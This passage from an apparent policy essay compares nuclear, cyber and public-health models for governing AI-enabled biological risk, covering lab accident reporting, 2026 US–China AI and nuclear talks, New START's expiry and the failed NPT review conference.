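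The two-person rule would be weaker in biology, because a colleague might not notice someone taking a trace of a culture. It would also double the staff needed for some experiments. But a second person can call for help after an accident, which is probably the better reason to require one for the most dangerous work.

Accident reporting may be the most useful practice to copy. Other countries learned of the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl two days after it happened, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross its borders. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created its own body for sharing lessons from mistakes. Its members know that a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all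 of them, so each has an interest in its competitors' safety.

Laboratories have a similar common interest, but their reporting is patchier. American laboratories must report losses and releases of select agents, but this rule doesn't cover many accidents with other pathogens. A fuller system would also collect reports of near misses and protect the people who make them. If one laboratory reports that a type of glove keeps tearing, others can replace theirs before anybody falls ill. Buchanan and colleagues recommend a trade association for biotechnology companies as "a very useful first step" in governance, and the association could run this system for industry. Honest reporting matters even more for laboratories than for reactors, because instruments in another country can detect a reactor's fallout, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl, but can't detect a laboratory worker's infection.

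A government can also check its own safeguards without trusting anyone else. The United States has reviewed whether its nuclear weapons could be used by accident or mistake, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear power to hold these "fail-safe" reviews regularly. Countries could review their riskiest laboratories in the same way, and each would become safer even if its rivals refused to do the same.

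### Talks between the United States and China

Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks* reported that analysts thought both leaders feared AI-aided bioweapons. Policy experts wanted a hotline for AI crises. In *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, Wormuth urged the two governments to promote mandatory screening of DNA orders and to share ways of testing what AI models can do in biology. She also wanted rules on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

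The US and Chinese governments have since taken up part of this agenda. In September they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would also share methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

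These agreements are about AI in general. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other that somebody is using a model to work on a pathogen, but only if both count that as a serious incident. The principle of human involvement covers military decisions, while Sherwood-Randall worries about commercial "cloud laboratories" that might make a virus ordered by an AI agent without any person checking the order. Requiring a person to approve risky orders would be a sensible civilian counterpart.

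The Belfer Center wants a separate dialogue with China on AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on talks about nuclear terrorism. Such talks are a better precedent than arms reduction because neither side has to give up a weapon or admit to having one. Political conflict can still interrupt them, though. The United States and Russia launched an international initiative against nuclear terrorism in 2006, and it suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

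In a brief for the Pacific Forum, a research institute, another Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, argues for cooperation on open-weight AI models. He warns that biological misuse of these models could do as much harm as a general nuclear war, or more. Anyone can copy a model that either country releases, so neither can manage this risk alone. Unofficial talks may help prepare for official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial talks to discuss the prospects for government talks and both countries' concern about biological risks.

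### Mistaken fears of a rival's programme

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, argues in *Trump-Xi Summit* that perceptions may drive the risk of AI-aided bioweapons more than capabilities do. Because biology is dual-use, outsiders have to guess at a government's intent. Paxton draws on political scientist Robert Jervis's finding that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival's actions and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China away from the best AI, while some people put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10–25%. China could read this as a threat and reconsider whether the United States wants bioweapons. If China then strengthened its own programme, the United States would become more suspicious in turn, a cycle political scientists call a security dilemma.

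The discovery of a secret laboratory can be weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a secret weapons programme, and then discovers that the rival has a secret high-security laboratory. If 90% of countries with a programme would have such a laboratory, but so would 60% of countries without one, the chance rises only to about 14%, yet a government that assumes the worst would act as if it were close to 100%.

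The Soviet case partly supports Paxton, since Ken Alibek stopped believing in a secret American programme only after he visited the United States. But the Soviet programme was real, and friendlier talks would not have revealed it. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), summarising Cross and Carus's case against a coming arms race, describes the threat they see as "persistent problem actors". Perceptions of a rival also play little part in a laboratory accident or an attack by an apocalyptic group. Paxton gives a good reason to talk to China, but capabilities remain just as dangerous.

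### How well has nuclear governance worked?

In 2026, it is difficult to treat the nuclear model as a settled success, as its advocates sometimes do. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. They had still not begun negotiations by December.

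Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The five recognised nuclear powers have held their own dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

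Earlier talks between pairs of these countries broke down over unrelated disputes. The United States ended its discussions with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. China met with the United States once on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. A channel for discussing biological risks could easily end the same way. It might last longer if health and laboratory officials ran it and both governments agreed to keep it open during other disputes.

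The NPT's 191 members review it every five years. Their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text, while Iran objected to this and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022, and the United States did so in 2015. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

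Even the draft had become much weaker by then. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had removed, including references to a successor to New START and to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The treaty and its members' obligations remain in force. A failed conference is a sign of strain, but it does not stop the IAEA's inspections.

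The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence of success than it seems. Suppose the risk has been 1% a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The chance of getting through those 77 years without a nuclear war would be about 46%, so the record is consistent with that level of risk. Yet the same annual risk would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century. The record on proliferation is more persuasive, because nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than Kennedy feared, and we can observe many countries that could have built a bomb and didn't.

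### Is biology more like cybersecurity?

The blog Global Dashboard quotes Chyba as saying in 2005 that biological terrorism had at least as much in common with cyberterrorism as with nuclear terrorism, and that "bio is moving closer to the 'cyber' end of the continuum". His prediction has held up fairly well. In both fields, many people have the tools, private companies do much of the work, and victims struggle to identify an attacker. A computer worm also copies itself from machine to machine, somewhat as a virus passes between people.

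The comparison with computer security fails on repairing damage. A software company can send a correction to a billion computers within days, at almost no cost per copy, and the owner of a damaged machine can restore it from a backup. Vaccines have to be manufactured and delivered dose by dose, and they can't help people who have already died. Computer security specialists also learn from constant attacks, while biological attacks are so rare that defenders get very little practice.

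People have learned to live with a steady level of cyberattacks. Buchanan and colleagues recommend something similar for biology, writing that "we will need to learn to accept some bio-insecurities" and manage risks that we cannot eliminate. This is reasonable for food poisoning or a contained laboratory accident, but it would be disastrous with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, because a single failure might start one.

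The Belfer Center describes biological risk as becoming a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risk, though still different from each. This is better than either analogy alone, because an engineered pandemic could cause harm on a nuclear scale, with the number of possible attackers closer to that in cybersecurity. Sherwood-Randall adds that, unlike in the nuclear case, private companies create some of the danger and also supply most of the defence. Restricting them too heavily could leave a country without the vaccines it needs.

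The Belfer Center's hybrid of nuclear and cyber governance does not show which model should guide a particular decision. Someone following the nuclear model would tightly control a dangerous experiment, while someone following the cyber model would be open about it so that others could find the flaws. Both models also come from national security, where the usual problem is an opponent. The Belfer Center's plan covers natural outbreaks and accidents, but a reader who remembered only the word "hybrid" might overlook them.

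The table compares an engineered contagious agent with each of these models and with natural disease.

| | Nuclear weapon | Computer worm | Natural outbreak | Engineered contagious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spread by itself? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone design it to beat defences? | Yes | Often | No, but it evolves | Possibly |
| Who could start it? | Nine states | Thousands of people | Nobody chooses to | States, perhaps small groups |
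| How soon can a remedy reach most people? | No real remedy | Days to weeks | Months to years | Months to years |

### Public health as a model

Natural disease is the closest analogy for how an outbreak spreads and how people can stop it. Doctors, laboratories and health agencies already have most of the skills that any response would need, and they start by helping patients, whatever caused the outbreak. Public health also gives countries a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on trusting each other's armies.

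The main weakness of public health planning is that it does not account for a deliberate attacker. Past epidemics help estimate how often influenza will cause a pandemic, but they are little help in predicting what an attacker would do, such as releasing a pathogen in several cities at once or choosing one that existing vaccines don't stop. After an attack, investigators may also need to preserve evidence for a court, while a hospital's priority is to treat people quickly and clean up.

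Governments also neglect public health between emergencies. Buchanan and colleagues describe a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations. Nuclear deterrence is a better model for staying prepared. The United States has kept submarine crews trained and at sea for more than 60 years in case of a war that has never come, and it has not treated the absence of war as a reason to stop. The Belfer Center proposes a reserve of laboratories and factories that would also be kept ready between emergencies, modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency.

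Health and security agencies need to work together on pandemic risk but keep their roles separate. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. After this became public, some parents refused polio vaccine for their children, and militants killed a number of vaccinators, whom they accused of spying. In 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would never again use a vaccination programme in its operations.
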